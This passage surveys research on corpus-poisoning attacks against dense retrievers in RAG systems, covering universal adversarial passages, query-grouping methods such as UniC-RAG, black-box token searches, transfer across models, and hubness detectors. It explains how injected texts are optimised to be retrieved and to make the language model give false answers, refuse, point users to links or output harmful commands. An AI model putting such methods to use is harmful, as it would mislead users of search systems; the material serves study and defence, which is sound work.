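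Li and colleagues also retrained the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model with a penalty for crowded embeddings. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 with no loss of ranking quality. The new model was not consistently better at handling misspelt or reworded queries. They give no poisoning results for it, so whether spreading out the embeddings would protect a retriever from universal passages remains untested.

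## 2025: choosing which queries share a passage

An attacker who can inject 100 passages has to decide which queries each one should target. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues used k-means to sort the queries into one cluster per passage. In 2025, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested k-means against seven alternatives and kept it. Geng and colleagues replaced it that same year with a method that makes the groups equal in size. With 100 passages, their attack, UniC-RAG, reached the top 5 results for 94.2% of its target queries on Natural Questions, compared with 82.0% using k-means.

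### The budget as a coverage problem

Every possible passage $a$ covers some set of queries, namely those whose thresholds it clears:

$$C(a)=\{q\in Q:\ \mathrm{sim}(q,a)>\epsilon_{q,k}\}$$

With a budget of $B$ passages, the attacker wants to cover as many queries as possible:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_B}\ \big|C(a_1)\cup\dots\cup C(a_B)\big|$$

A query counts once, however many passages reach it, so a passage's value depends on which queries the others already cover. Choosing a fixed number of passages to reach as many queries as possible is called a maximum coverage problem. An attacker who wanted to reach every query with as few documents as possible would have to solve a related problem, set cover, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain everything.

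Both problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But for maximum coverage, a simple greedy method always gets fairly close to the best possible coverage. It picks the set that covers the most items, then the set that adds the most new ones, and so on until it has picked the allowed number of sets.

Suppose there are six queries, three candidate passages, and a budget of two passages. One passage covers queries 1, 2, 3 and 4, another covers 1, 2 and 5, and the last covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with the passage that covers four queries and can then add only one more query, for a total of five. The other two passages together cover all six.

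The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Suppose that the best $B$ passages cover 100 queries and the greedy method has covered 40 so far. The best $B$ passages cover at least 60 queries that it has missed, so at least one of them would add $60/B$ or more. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap, and after $B$ choices the gap is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{B}\Big)^{B}\le\frac{1}{e}\approx 37\%$$

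of the best possible coverage. The greedy method thus always achieves at least 63% of the optimum. For arbitrary sets, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless NP-hard problems turn out to be easy after all.

This guarantee assumes that the method can check every candidate on a fixed list. An attacker has no such list, because the candidates are all possible texts, and finding the one that adds the most queries is itself a hard search problem. If each search found a passage that added half as many queries as the best one would, the same argument would guarantee only 39%.

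### A proof that fails and older results that hold

Ben-Tov and Sharif present a proof that dividing the queries optimally is NP-hard. They translate any set cover problem into a retrieval problem, so a fast method for solving the retrieval problem would also solve set cover quickly. Each element becomes a query vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so the queries are all at right angles to one another. Each set becomes a passage vector with a 1 in the position of each of its elements. Every threshold is 1, and the budget stays the same.

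However, the definition also requires passage vectors to have length 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical, so no passage can cover two of these queries. For example, the vector $(1,1,0,0)$, which stands for a set of two elements, has length 1.41. Scaled down to length 1, it scores 0.71 on both queries and covers neither. This makes the retrieval problem trivial, because $B$ passages can always cover exactly $B$ queries, or all the queries if there are fewer than $B$.

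Allowing longer vectors doesn't fix the proof, because a single vector of all ones would then cover every query. The proof fails because the translation leaves out the sets. Suppose there are four elements and a budget of two sets. Two sets are enough to cover everything if the permitted sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, but not if they are the four single-element sets. Both cases translate into the same four queries with the same thresholds and budget, so the retrieval problem has the same answer for both.

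The conclusion is still correct, and older results in geometry support it. In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, Johnson and Preparata asked which half of a sphere contains the most of $n$ given points. A hemisphere is the set of points on the sphere with a positive dot product with some direction, so this is the retrieval problem with one passage and every threshold at zero. They proved that the problem is NP-hard if the number of dimensions isn't fixed in advance. A method that worked for all thresholds would also work for zero, so choosing the best position is hard even for a single passage.

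The question came from political science, where each point is a voter's position on several issues and the best direction is a platform that a majority would probably support. Johnson and Preparata also gave an exact method whose running time, for a fixed number of dimensions $d$, grows as $n^{d-1}\log n$. This is practical for 1,000 points in three dimensions, but for the same number of points in the 768 dimensions of a typical retriever, $n^{d-1}$ would have more than 2,300 digits.

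Finding the best single passage for a retriever that ranks by dot product becomes the hemisphere problem if the thresholds are positive and nothing limits the length of the passage vector. A long enough vector then clears the threshold of every query with which it has a positive dot product, so the best passage points towards the centre of the densest hemisphere or in another direction that keeps the same queries on its side. Real encoders limit length, but this helps explain why one passage could reach so many queries on Contriever, where the search found unusually long vectors.

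With cosine similarity, vector length doesn't matter, and the passage must fall within a smaller region around each query. For vectors of length 1, a cosine above $\epsilon$ is the same as a distance below $\sqrt{2-2\epsilon}$, so a threshold of 0.82 requires the passage to be within 0.6 of the query. *Complexity of Product Positioning and Ball Intersection Problems* studies almost the same task in marketing. Each customer will buy any product close enough to their ideal, and a company has to position one new product so that as many customers as possible will buy it. This problem is also NP-hard, except when the number of dimensions is fixed. The company can place its product anywhere, though, whereas a cosine retriever in effect places every passage on a sphere.

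Even a nearly optimal passage is hard to guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Densest Region Detection*, by Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, shows that no efficient method can always find a hemisphere whose number of points is within 0.7% of the maximum, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019), which studies how a campaign can win over as many people as possible, derives a much stronger limit from later work on machine learning. Even if some hemisphere contains 99% of the points, no efficient method can be sure of finding one with more than 51%. Finding one with half is easy, because if you pick any hemisphere, either that hemisphere or its opposite contains at least half of the points that aren't on the boundary.

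The problem becomes easier if the points lie well inside the region. For balls of a fixed size, Ben-David and colleagues found an efficient method that covers at least as many points as the best ball contains with some fixed margin to spare. If one position could reach 95 queries, but only 80 of them with that margin, the method would reach at least 80. This would be of limited use against a retriever, because many thresholds seem to lie just below the score of the best passage, and a small margin would exclude many of those queries.

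All of these limits apply to worst-case arrangements of points. Real queries cluster by subject, and the attacks in this field work without any guarantee. The results still mean that an attacker generally can't know whether a better division of the queries exists, and neither can a defender who uses such an attack to test a system.

### K-means against greedy cover

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods in the setting of their attack on general queries, with 25,000 sample queries and a separate set for testing. They used the centroids themselves instead of text, so the results depend on how each method divides the queries, not on how hard it is to find text that matches a centroid.

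Three of the alternatives were clustering methods. K-medoids centres each cluster on an actual query instead of an average, DBSCAN looks for dense regions of points, and a version of k-means discards 5% of the queries as outliers. The other four were versions of greedy set cover. They used the 25,000 queries' own vectors as a fixed list of candidates and repeatedly picked the one that cleared the most thresholds.

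These four versions used different thresholds. One used each query's true threshold for the top 10. The others used the score of the passage annotators had marked as the right answer, 90% of that score, or the average of those scores over all queries. All four require access to the corpus, which Ben-Tov and Sharif assume the attacker doesn't have.

K-means usually gave the highest coverage, even though it used no information about the corpus. The greedy version with the true top-10 thresholds was the best of the four, and it beat k-means at budgets below 100 on some retrievers, including MiniLM. In one case its lead was about half a percentage point. A lead of that size would be a large relative gain on MiniLM, where the centroids of 100 k-means clusters cover only 1.3% of the queries.

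The greedy method usually did worse even though it had the true thresholds and a mathematical guarantee. One reason is that it forms each group from the queries that one query's own vector would cover, but the attack then uses the group's centroid, which is usually more similar to the rest of the group and can cover more queries. The 63% guarantee also applies only to the queries in the sample, not to held-out ones.

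Ben-Tov and Sharif offer a theoretical reason for preferring k-means as well, which is that it maximises the total similarity between pairs of queries in the same cluster. This isn't quite right. If all the similarities are positive, that total is largest when nearly all the queries are in one cluster, because this creates the most pairs. For vectors of length 1, k-means actually maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}|C_i|\,\|c_i\|^2$$

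where $|C_i|$ is the number of queries in cluster $i$ and $\|c_i\|$ is the length of its centroid. The average similarity that a passage can have with its cluster is at most $\|c_i\|$, so k-means comes close to maximising the average similarity that the attack could achieve across all queries. That is a good argument for k-means, but average similarity is only a proxy for coverage.

### Making the groups equal

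Geng and colleagues observed that k-means can produce some clusters with more than 20 queries and others with only one. A passage for a large cluster has to be retrieved for many queries at once, while a passage for a single-query cluster may be retrieved for only that query. Their method instead fixes the group sizes in advance.

For 500 queries and 100 passages, each group gets five queries. The method picks 100 queries at random, one to start each group. It then fills the first group by repeatedly adding the unassigned query with the highest average similarity to those already in the group. When the group has five queries, the method moves on to the next. If the queries don't divide evenly, any left over join the groups they are most similar to.

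Suppose six query vectors in a plane point at 0, 12, 20, 40, 90 and 100 degrees, and the attacker wants two groups of three, starting from the queries at 12 and 90 degrees. The first group gets the query at 20 degrees, then the one at 0. The second gets the query at 100 degrees, then the one at 40, which is the only one left, although it is much closer to the first group. K-means with the same starting points would put the query at 40 degrees in the first group, giving groups of four and two.

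The order in which the groups fill up also matters, because the first group is filled from all 400 unassigned queries, while the last gets the four that remain, whatever their subject. Some groups may therefore be equal in size to the others but contain queries that have little in common.

Geng and colleagues also changed where the text search starts. The first passage starts from blank placeholder tokens, as in earlier attacks, but each later one starts from the finished text of the passage before it. They call this greedy initialisation, though it is unrelated to greedy set cover. It works because a passage that already ranks high for one group of queries is often a better start for the next group than blank tokens. A good start probably matters more here than it did in 2023, because the search runs for only 500 rounds instead of 5,000.

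On Natural Questions, top-5 coverage was 77.2% with k-means and blank starts, 82.0% with k-means and reused passages, and 94.2% with equal groups and reused passages. Geng and colleagues credit these two changes for their lead over the 2023 attack. That attack reached 66.8% when they extended it to carry the same instruction to the language model. But their version scored about 10 points higher than that even without either change, so some other difference between the two programs must also have helped.

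They then compared six ways of forming the groups, always with reused passages. They targeted 500 known queries per collection and used Contriever as the retriever. The Wikipedia collection uses questions from Natural Questions. The table gives top-5 coverage with 100 injected passages.

| Grouping | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Wikipedia | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random groups of five | 72.2% | 61.2% | 62.6% | 98.6% |
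| HDBSCAN | 63.4% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 98.8% |
| DBSCAN | 74.0% | 64.2% | 65.2% | 98.6% |
| K-means | 82.0% | 69.2% | 76.6% | 99.8% |
| Bisecting k-means | 86.4% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 98.8% |
| Equal groups by similarity | 94.2% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 99.6% |

HotpotQA is a poor test for comparing the methods, since even random groups reach 98.6% of its queries. On the other three collections, equal groups beat k-means by 11 to 15 percentage points. Equal size alone is not enough, because random groups of five are also equal and do worse than k-means. Bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two, also beat ordinary k-means on these three collections, by as much as 9.4 points on MS MARCO. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN normally infer the number of groups from the data, and Geng and colleagues ran them with default settings, so they may be able to do better than their low figures here.

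To show that large clusters weaken the attack, Geng and colleagues took the two largest k-means clusters, which held 54 queries in total, and injected only the two passages built for them. The passages reached 29 of the 54 queries (53.7%). Geng and colleagues contrast this with the much higher coverage of the full attack, but the full attack used one passage for every five queries, while this test used one for every 27.

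The two passages covered 14.5 queries each on average, whereas a passage built for a group of five can cover only five queries in its own group, so the large clusters used the passage budget efficiently. They also seem to have barely reduced the full attack's coverage. The paper plots cluster sizes for HotpotQA, where k-means covered 499 of the 500 queries with all 100 passages. If the 54 queries came from the same run, passages built for other clusters must have reached nearly all of the 25 that these two missed.

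The smallest k-means clusters may therefore be a bigger problem than the largest. Covering 500 queries with 100 passages requires an average of five queries per passage, so each passage used on a cluster of one or two leaves more queries for the others to cover, which equal groups avoid. Geng and colleagues don't report results for the small clusters separately, so this explanation is untested.

UniC-RAG also worked on the other three retrievers tested, Contriever-MS and two versions of DPR, but less well on DPR. On HotpotQA, 100 passages reached the top 5 for 98.2% of the queries on Contriever-MS, 64.2% on the DPR model trained on several collections and 61.4% on the one trained only on Natural Questions. Even on DPR, that is about three queries per passage. HotpotQA was the easiest of the four collections. All four retrievers ranked by dot product, so these results are weak evidence about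 retrievers that use cosine similarity.

### Compared with one text per query

An attacker who already knows the queries could write a text for each one. Geng and colleagues compared UniC-RAG with two such attacks. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, builds a text that makes the language model give a chosen wrong answer to one question. Jamming, by Shafran and colleagues, makes the system refuse to answer a question, and includes a copy of that question in its text so that the text is retrieved.

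With a budget of 100, the two per-query attacks could target only 100 of the 500 queries, which Geng and colleagues chose at random. They also gave these attacks a budget of 500, enough for one text per query. The first number in each table cell is the number of queries for which an injected text reached the top 5. The second is the number for which the language model, Llama-3-8B, then gave the kind of response the attacker wanted.

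| Attack | Texts | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Wikipedia | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 100 | 82 / 82 | 81 / 81 | 84 / 84 | 346 / 346 |
| Jamming | 100 | 98 / 98 | 81 / 81 | 93 / 93 | 209 / 209 |
| UniC-RAG | 100 | 471 / 411 | 422 / 366 | 438 / 341 | 498 / 454 |
| PoisonedRAG | 500 | 302 / 300 | 252 / 252 | 252 / 252 | 427 / 427 |
| Jamming | 500 | 486 / 486 | 420 / 420 | 466 / 466 | 500 / 500 |

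At the same budget of 100 texts, UniC-RAG is far ahead. On Natural Questions, it covers nearly five times as many queries as Jamming, whose texts are rarely retrieved for any question except the one they copy. On HotpotQA, however, 100 PoisonedRAG texts built for 100 queries reached 346, an average of 3.5 per text, though they weren't designed to be universal. This is another sign that HotpotQA with Contriever is a poor test of how well an attack divides queries among its passages.

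With 500 texts, Jamming covers about as many queries as UniC-RAG does with 100. Geng and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for coverage, but Jamming changed 75 more answers on Natural Questions and 125 more on Wikipedia. An attacker who can add 500 documents as easily as 100 would do better with Jamming, which is simpler and needs no access to the retriever's weights. UniC-RAG has the advantage if each document is hard to place or likely to attract attention, because it changes 4.1 answers per text on Natural Questions, compared with about one for Jamming.

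PoisonedRAG did much worse than Jamming at the larger budget, although both had one text per query. Similarly, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that copying the query into a passage worked better on Contriever than the older kind of token search.

The two attacks also differ in how often a retrieved text changes the answer. Jamming did so every time on all four collections, but UniC-RAG did so for only 411 of the 471 queries it covered on Natural Questions. The attacks' different goals could explain part of this gap. Geng and colleagues designed UniC-RAG's default texts to make the model send the user to a link, and a refusal to answer may be easier to induce. But when they designed UniC-RAG texts to cause refusals on HotpotQA, the texts still changed only about 85% of the answers with five retrieved passages, compared with 100% for Jamming with 500 texts.

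A copied question probably makes Jamming's text look relevant to the model, while the optimised half of a UniC-RAG text was chosen only for its effect on the retriever. Geng and colleagues found that coverage kept rising as they made this half longer or optimised it for more rounds, but the number of changed answers eventually fell. They suggest that the optimised words then weaken the instruction's effect on the model.

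The instruction also affects retrieval. On HotpotQA, texts meant to produce a link or a refusal reached the top 5 for at least 99.4% of the queries, but texts meant to produce a harmful computer command did so for only 88% to 90%. An instruction to produce such a command has little in common with an ordinary question, and the optimised words have to compensate for that. With the same retrieved passages and the default aim, the share of changed answers also varied by language model, from 72.8% to 90.8% across seven models.

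The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 90% with 100 texts and up to 2,000 queries. In the main experiments with 500 queries, the attack changed more than 90% of answers only on HotpotQA, and the average across all four collections was 81.2%.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

K-means came first in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison and third in the one by Geng and colleagues, but the results don't directly contradict each other. The two methods that beat k-means in the tests by Geng and colleagues, equal groups and bisecting k-means, were not among the seven alternatives that Ben-Tov and Sharif tried. Both comparisons included DBSCAN, which did worse than k-means each time. It isn't known whether equal groups would also win in Ben-Tov and Sharif's setting, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

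In that setting, 25,000 sample queries were divided among 100 passages, so a group had 250 queries on average instead of five. No passage is likely to be retrieved for all 250, so it makes sense to target the densest part of each group. Forcing every group to the same size could split a dense region among several passages that are retrieved for mostly the same queries, while leaving other passages with scattered ones. Very small clusters may also have been less of a problem with so many queries. If they had been a serious problem, the version of k-means that discards outliers should have done better than the ordinary version, but overall it did not.

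Geng and colleagues also tested the attack on the queries they had used to build it. In that test, covering five unrelated questions is worthwhile because each one that retrieves the passage counts towards the result. On held-out queries, the five questions help only if they predict what other people will ask, and the average of five unrelated questions is a poor predictor. K-means groups queries that are close together, so a new query near one of them is more likely to be near the group's centroid too.

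The retriever probably matters most for the weakest groups. On Contriever, where long vectors raise every score, even random groups of five gave 72.2% coverage on Natural Questions. With cosine similarity, if five queries have an average cosine of zero between them, a passage's average similarity to the five is at most $\sqrt{1/5}$, or about 0.45. Copied queries scored well above that on MiniLM, and most of them still missed the top 10. The equal-size method fills its last groups with whatever queries remain, so those groups would be nearly useless on such a retriever.

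Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison is limited because it used bare vectors rather than real text. In practice, the search may find text that matches some centroids much better than others, so the division that looks best with vectors may not be best with actual passages. Geng and colleagues used real text, so their result includes this effect.

Both attacks also fix the query groups before building any passage. An attacker could instead build one passage at a time and drop the queries it is retrieved for before building the next, as work on master faces did with people. This might take many fewer passages, since a passage built for one group is often retrieved for queries in others. But an attacker who can't read the corpus doesn't know which queries a finished passage already covers.

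## 2025 to 2026: attackers who lack the queries or the model

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had a sample of real queries and the retriever's weights. Someone who wants to poison a company's search system may have neither. Between December 2024 and late 2026, four groups of researchers tested attacks that do without the queries, the weights or both.

Their results are easy to misread because papers use words like "universal" and "query-agnostic" for three different properties. The words can mean that one item works for many queries (as a universal passage does), that the attacker can build it without knowing any queries, or that it works on any retriever, including ones the attacker had no access to.

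An attack can work for many queries, work on many retrievers, or require no knowledge of the queries, without doing all three. The passages that Zhong and colleagues built for Contriever in 2023 worked for thousands of queries, but building them required a large sample of queries, and they failed on other retrievers. A text that copies a question often ranks high on many retrievers, but the attacker has to know the question. Someone who rewrites a news article around a false claim needs no queries, but search systems will mostly return the rewrite to people who ask about that article.

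### One photograph for 21,000 captions

The clearest case of one item being retrieved for many queries comes from image search. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) attacked models that embed pictures and text in the same space, so that a written query can find a photograph. Their main collection has 5,000 photographs and uses 25,000 captions as queries.

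The attack started with a random photograph and the centroid of the embeddings of 100 random captions. It then adjusted the photograph's pixels in 1,000 small steps to move its embedding closer to the centroid. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the picture still looked much the same. On ImageBind, an openly available model, the altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub in the collection ranked first for 102.

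Using more than 100 captions brought little further gain. When Zhang and colleagues aimed at the average of the captions (the centroid), the photograph ranked first for 85.1% of captions, compared with only 11.8% when they aimed at the most central single caption.

Pixels are easier to optimise than words. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and the attacker can move each one slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. A 50-token passage has only 50 places to change, and every change swaps a whole token, for which the gradient is a rougher guide. The picture also keeps its original content, such as an advertisement, while an optimised passage usually contains gibberish.

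But pixels are only part of the explanation. In ImageBind, captions lie near other captions and pictures near other pictures, with a wide gap between the two groups. A random caption has an average cosine similarity of 0.219 with the other captions, while a random picture averages 0.014 with the captions. The correct picture averages 0.311 with its own caption. By the formula for the length of a centroid, an item at the centre of the captions should average about $\sqrt{0.219}\approx 0.47$ with them, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. Their altered photograph averaged 0.392, which is lower than an item at the centre but higher than the average for correct pictures.

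Searching for pictures with other pictures removes this advantage, because the queries and the collection are on the same side of the gap. In a test with photographs of birds, the attacker could adjust pixels just as freely, but the altered picture ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. It reached the top 10 for 67% to 91% of queries, in a collection of only 200 pictures. The bird photographs also differ from the captioned ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Still, it suggests that the gap, which text-only search lacks, matters at least as much as the freedom to adjust pixels.

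Sound recordings are about as vulnerable as photographs. One altered clip in a collection of 816 ranked first for 52% of written descriptions on one model and 58% on another. All of these collections are far smaller than MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages. In a larger collection, more queries would have a close match that outscores the altered item.

### Borrowed queries and no queries

An attacker who can't get real queries can collect similar ones. Zhang and colleagues built pictures using captions from other collections and tested them on the same 25,000 photograph captions. With captions of videos, the picture ranked first for 35.8% of the test captions and reached the top 10 for 76.8%. The figures were 10.6% and 41.9% with descriptions of sounds, and 4.8% and 23.0% with descriptions of birds. The attack therefore loses most of its effect if the substitutes describe different things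 from the real queries.

Pictures aimed at a single cluster of captions did much better with substitutes, ranking first for 72% to 97% of the real captions in their cluster. However, Zhang and colleagues formed these clusters from the substitute and real captions together, which an attacker without the real captions could not do.

Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, used no queries at all. Their attack takes a document from the corpus and produces a nonsensical text with nearly the same embedding. A retriever computes a vector for each token of the document. One small network, trained afresh for every document, alters these vectors, and another network turns the altered vectors back into tokens. The training reduces

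$$L=L_{\mathrm{MSE}}-\min(L_{\mathrm{CE}},\,5)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the mean squared difference between the altered and original vectors, and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ grows as the new tokens depart from the document's own. The cap of 5 keeps the search from sacrificing similarity to make the wording ever more different. Like the attack on photographs, this method follows gradients through a continuous space, though it still has to end in real tokens. It takes about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time of a fast HotFlip search.

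In their main test, Li, Lupart and colleagues measured whether such a text is retrieved for the query of the document it imitates, not whether it reaches many queries. They took up to 100 queries from each of six collections, imitated the top-ranked document for each query, and checked where the imitation landed in the same ranking. It entered the top 10 for 32% to 50% of the queries, compared with 45% to 77% for HotFlip, which targeted the same documents.

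Even a perfect imitation of a passage would usually reach very few queries. Natural Questions has 3,452 test queries, so their top-10 lists hold 34,520 places for 2.7 million passages. Each passage therefore appears in an average of 0.013 lists, and perfect copies of 100 average passages would together reach about one test query.

Li, Lupart and colleagues also tried a better way to choose which documents to imitate. This version clusters the documents rather than the queries and imitates the document nearest the centre of each cluster. Natural hubs tend to lie near these centres, so the chosen documents probably appear in more result lists than average, but they don't report how many queries each adversarial text reaches. They report high success on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, with a budget of 0.01% of the corpus, or about 38 documents.

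Their success rate, however, counts a query as a success once one injected text outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, and queries in Touché-2020 have 19 relevant documents on average. It therefore doesn't measure coverage. In the main test, on a web collection with about 95 relevant documents per query, texts made by adding random noise succeeded on 73.5% of queries by this measure and reached the top 10 for 2.3%. The attack needs no known query, but the evidence doesn't show that its texts are universal passages.

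### Guessing what people will ask

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) also starts from a real document but tries to predict the questions people will ask about it. A language model lists the document's factual claims. For each claim, it writes three questions in each of six roles: novice, learner, explorer, critic, expert and analyst. The roles come from David Ellis's 1987 study of how people look for information. The model then writes a false version of the document that includes some of these questions. It revises the text for up to 20 rounds without using the target system, guided instead by a substitute retriever and a substitute language model.

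In each of 1,000 trials per collection, Chen and colleagues injected one document, asked one real question that they had not used in the attack, and then removed the document. The table gives the share of trials in which the retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, placed the document in the top 5. The attacker falsifies one chosen fact in the single-fact setting and many of the document's claims in the whole-document setting. The last column shows the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, adapted to use the same guessed questions and a substitute retriever.

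| Collection | Documents | MIRAGE, single fact | MIRAGE, whole document | 2023 attack, whole document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 40,100 | 75.7% | 40.2% | 48.9% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 2,110 | 99.7% | 40.5% | 47.1% |
| TiEBe (news events) | 3,110 | 100.0% | 89.7% | 92.6% |

These percentages are averages over many documents, each tested on a single question. The 40.2% means that 402 of 1,000 documents were retrieved for their question. It doesn't measure how many different questions one document would be retrieved for. FinQA has about three questions per document, so Chen and colleagues could have tested each document on at least a few.

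The single-fact setting also gives the attacker more information than the paper's term "query-agnostic" suggests. When the language model guesses the questions, its instructions include the correct answer to the real question, so the attacker knows which fact the user will ask about, though not the wording. The whole-document setting is the fairer test of an attacker without queries, and retrieval there is much lower on two of the three collections.

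Much of the retrieval also comes from the choice of document, because every test question concerns the document that the attacker rewrote. On BioASQ, even a minimal version of the single-fact attack, without the list of claims or the woven-in questions, reached the top 5 in 47.2% of trials. Adding the six roles to a nearly complete version raised the figure modestly, from 74.2% to 80.3%. The last step, which trains the text to mislead the language model, lowered it to 75.7%.

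MIRAGE's advantage comes from that step. In the whole-document setting, the adapted 2023 attack got its text retrieved slightly more often than MIRAGE on every collection. But on BioASQ, the language model then repeated the false claims in 73 of 1,000 trials, compared with 188 for MIRAGE.

### Building on one model and attacking another

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to attack an image model without its weights. In the first, they altered a photograph to work on three other models at once, hoping it would also work on the target. In the second, they submitted 100,000 versions of the photograph to the target model and used the returned embeddings to guide a random search. The table shows how often the photograph ranked first. The attacker had real captions in every case.

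| Target model | With its weights | Built on the three others | With 100,000 submissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The two high figures in the middle column come from attacks on models that were hardly unknown to the attacker. ImageBind uses the same core image encoder as OpenCLIP-ViT, and their retrieval scores before the attack differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When either was the target, the other was among the three substitute models used to build the photographs. OpenCLIP-RN50 was the easiest target when the attacker had its weights, but the hardest when the photographs were built on the other three models. Zhang and colleagues argue that few image encoders are in wide use, so an attacker can often guess a closely related one. This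 is plausible, but the attack's success then depends on guessing correctly.

They also tested the attack on an image search application that Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings, publishes as an example. The application runs on a private variant of CLIP, the model family that includes OpenCLIP. The collection was again the 200 bird photographs, where a picture placed at random would reach the top 5 for about 2.5% of queries. Pictures built on OpenCLIP-ViT reached the top 5 for 31.7% and ranked first for 7.5%. An attack can thus carry over to a model the attacker has never seen, though an example application with 200 pictures is far from a working business system.

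Readable text transfers better to other models. All the MIRAGE results in the table above come from documents that Chen and colleagues refined on one retriever, bge-m3, and tested on another. Documents refined on an OpenAI retriever reached the top 5 of bge-m3 in 75.1% of single-fact trials. Li, Lupart and colleagues found something similar when they tested their texts on four other ranking models. The texts that transferred best were real documents with 30% of the tokens replaced at random, which kept most of the original words.

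Both results fit the explanation for the failures of 2023, that different retrievers respond similarly to ordinary meaning but not to optimised gibberish. They also suggest that two of the three properties conflict. A text close in meaning to one document can work on many retrievers, but it serves a limited range of queries. If a text serves unrelated queries, it has no single meaning to which different retrievers would respond similarly. No experiment here tests this trade-off directly.

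### Twenty-one cents per query

An attacker who can get embeddings of chosen texts from the target's embedding service needs neither the model's weights nor a substitute model. Chang, Bao and colleagues relied on such access in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026). Their attacker knows the target query and searches for ten tokens to put in front of a fixed message so that the system retrieves it.

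For each of the ten positions, the search keeps a table with a probability for every token in the vocabulary, all equal at first. It draws 5,000 sequences from these tables, scores each by its cosine similarity to the query, and keeps the best fifth. Then it updates every probability by

$$p_{\text{new}}=0.45\,p_{\text{old}}+0.55\,p_{\text{best}}$$

where $p_{\text{best}}$ is the token's share of that position among the best sequences. A token with a probability of 1% that fills the position in 5% of the best sequences rises to 3.2%. After 30 rounds and up to 150,000 calls to the service, the attacker takes the best sequence. This costs $0.21 per query with models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive model from Alibaba.

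Chang and colleagues report "near-100% retrieval" across 11 collections. With ten tokens on an open model, the text reached the top 5 for an average of 94.1% of queries, but the figure was 74.0% on MS MARCO, 77.5% on ArguAna and 87.6% on TREC-COVID. Corpus size didn't explain the differences. The threshold score explained them better. On MS MARCO, it was as high as 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded.

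They also call the vulnerability "universal", meaning that it affects every model they tried. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded for 90% to 100% of queries on all eight embedding models, including three commercial ones, but this required new text for each model. Texts built on OpenAI's model also worked fairly well on the others, reaching the top 5 for 74% of queries on average across all eight models, including OpenAI's own. Texts built on the other seven models succeeded on OpenAI's for only 0% to 30% of queries. Apart from the average, these percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on about ten queries.

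Chang and colleagues also did not test whether one text could serve several different queries. For each of 100 queries per collection, they built one text and tried it on that query alone. They did optimise a text for several paraphrases of the same query, which made up for the small loss that rewording otherwise caused. In a separate test with ten questions about a company's emails, software agents reworded the questions before searching, and the ten-token texts still reached the top 5 in at least 98% of cases. Their texts therefore work for different wordings of one question, which is a much weaker result than working for different questions.

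At these prices, a universal passage saves an attacker little on computing. Twenty texts for twenty known queries cost $4.20, so one passage that reached the same queries could save at most that much, and might cost more to build. But if each document takes even a dollar's worth of work to place, placing one instead of twenty saves $19, which is more than the whole computing bill.

An attacker who doesn't know the queries can't tailor a text to each one, but the same search could aim for the centroid of some sample queries, since the service will embed those as well. Zhang and colleagues tried this with random search on photographs and had little success. The prospects look better for text, because Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter attack also worked on OpenAI's closed model, though they had sample queries on the subject.

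## 2025 to 2026: how retrieval pipelines and detectors respond

Retrieval frequency can reveal a passage that targets many unrelated queries, but not one that targets a single query. In the 2023 experiments on Contriever, a single adversarial passage appeared in the top 20 results for about 2,900 of the 3,452 test queries from Natural Questions, while most ordinary passages appear in none of those results. A passage built for one question may appear only in that question's results, as a useful document might.

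### Counting how often each item appears

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that searches an index for hubs. In their tests, the scanner ran 10,000 sample queries and retrieved 20 items for each. Half the queries were the embeddings of random items in the collection, and half were the centres of clusters of items. An operator with a log of real queries can use those as well.

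The main score is frequency. The scanner adds up each item's appearances, with more weight for high ranks and close matches, and compares the total $h_i$ with the median. Leaving aside a constant factor, the score is

$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\mathrm{median}(h)}{\mathrm{MAD}(h)}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the totals from their own median. Suppose five items have totals of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60. The median is 4 and the MAD is 1, so the last item scores 56. With the mean and standard deviation it would score only 2.0, because the hub itself raises both.

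A second score measures spread. The scanner sorts the sample queries into $C$ clusters and computes

$$\mathrm{spread}=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

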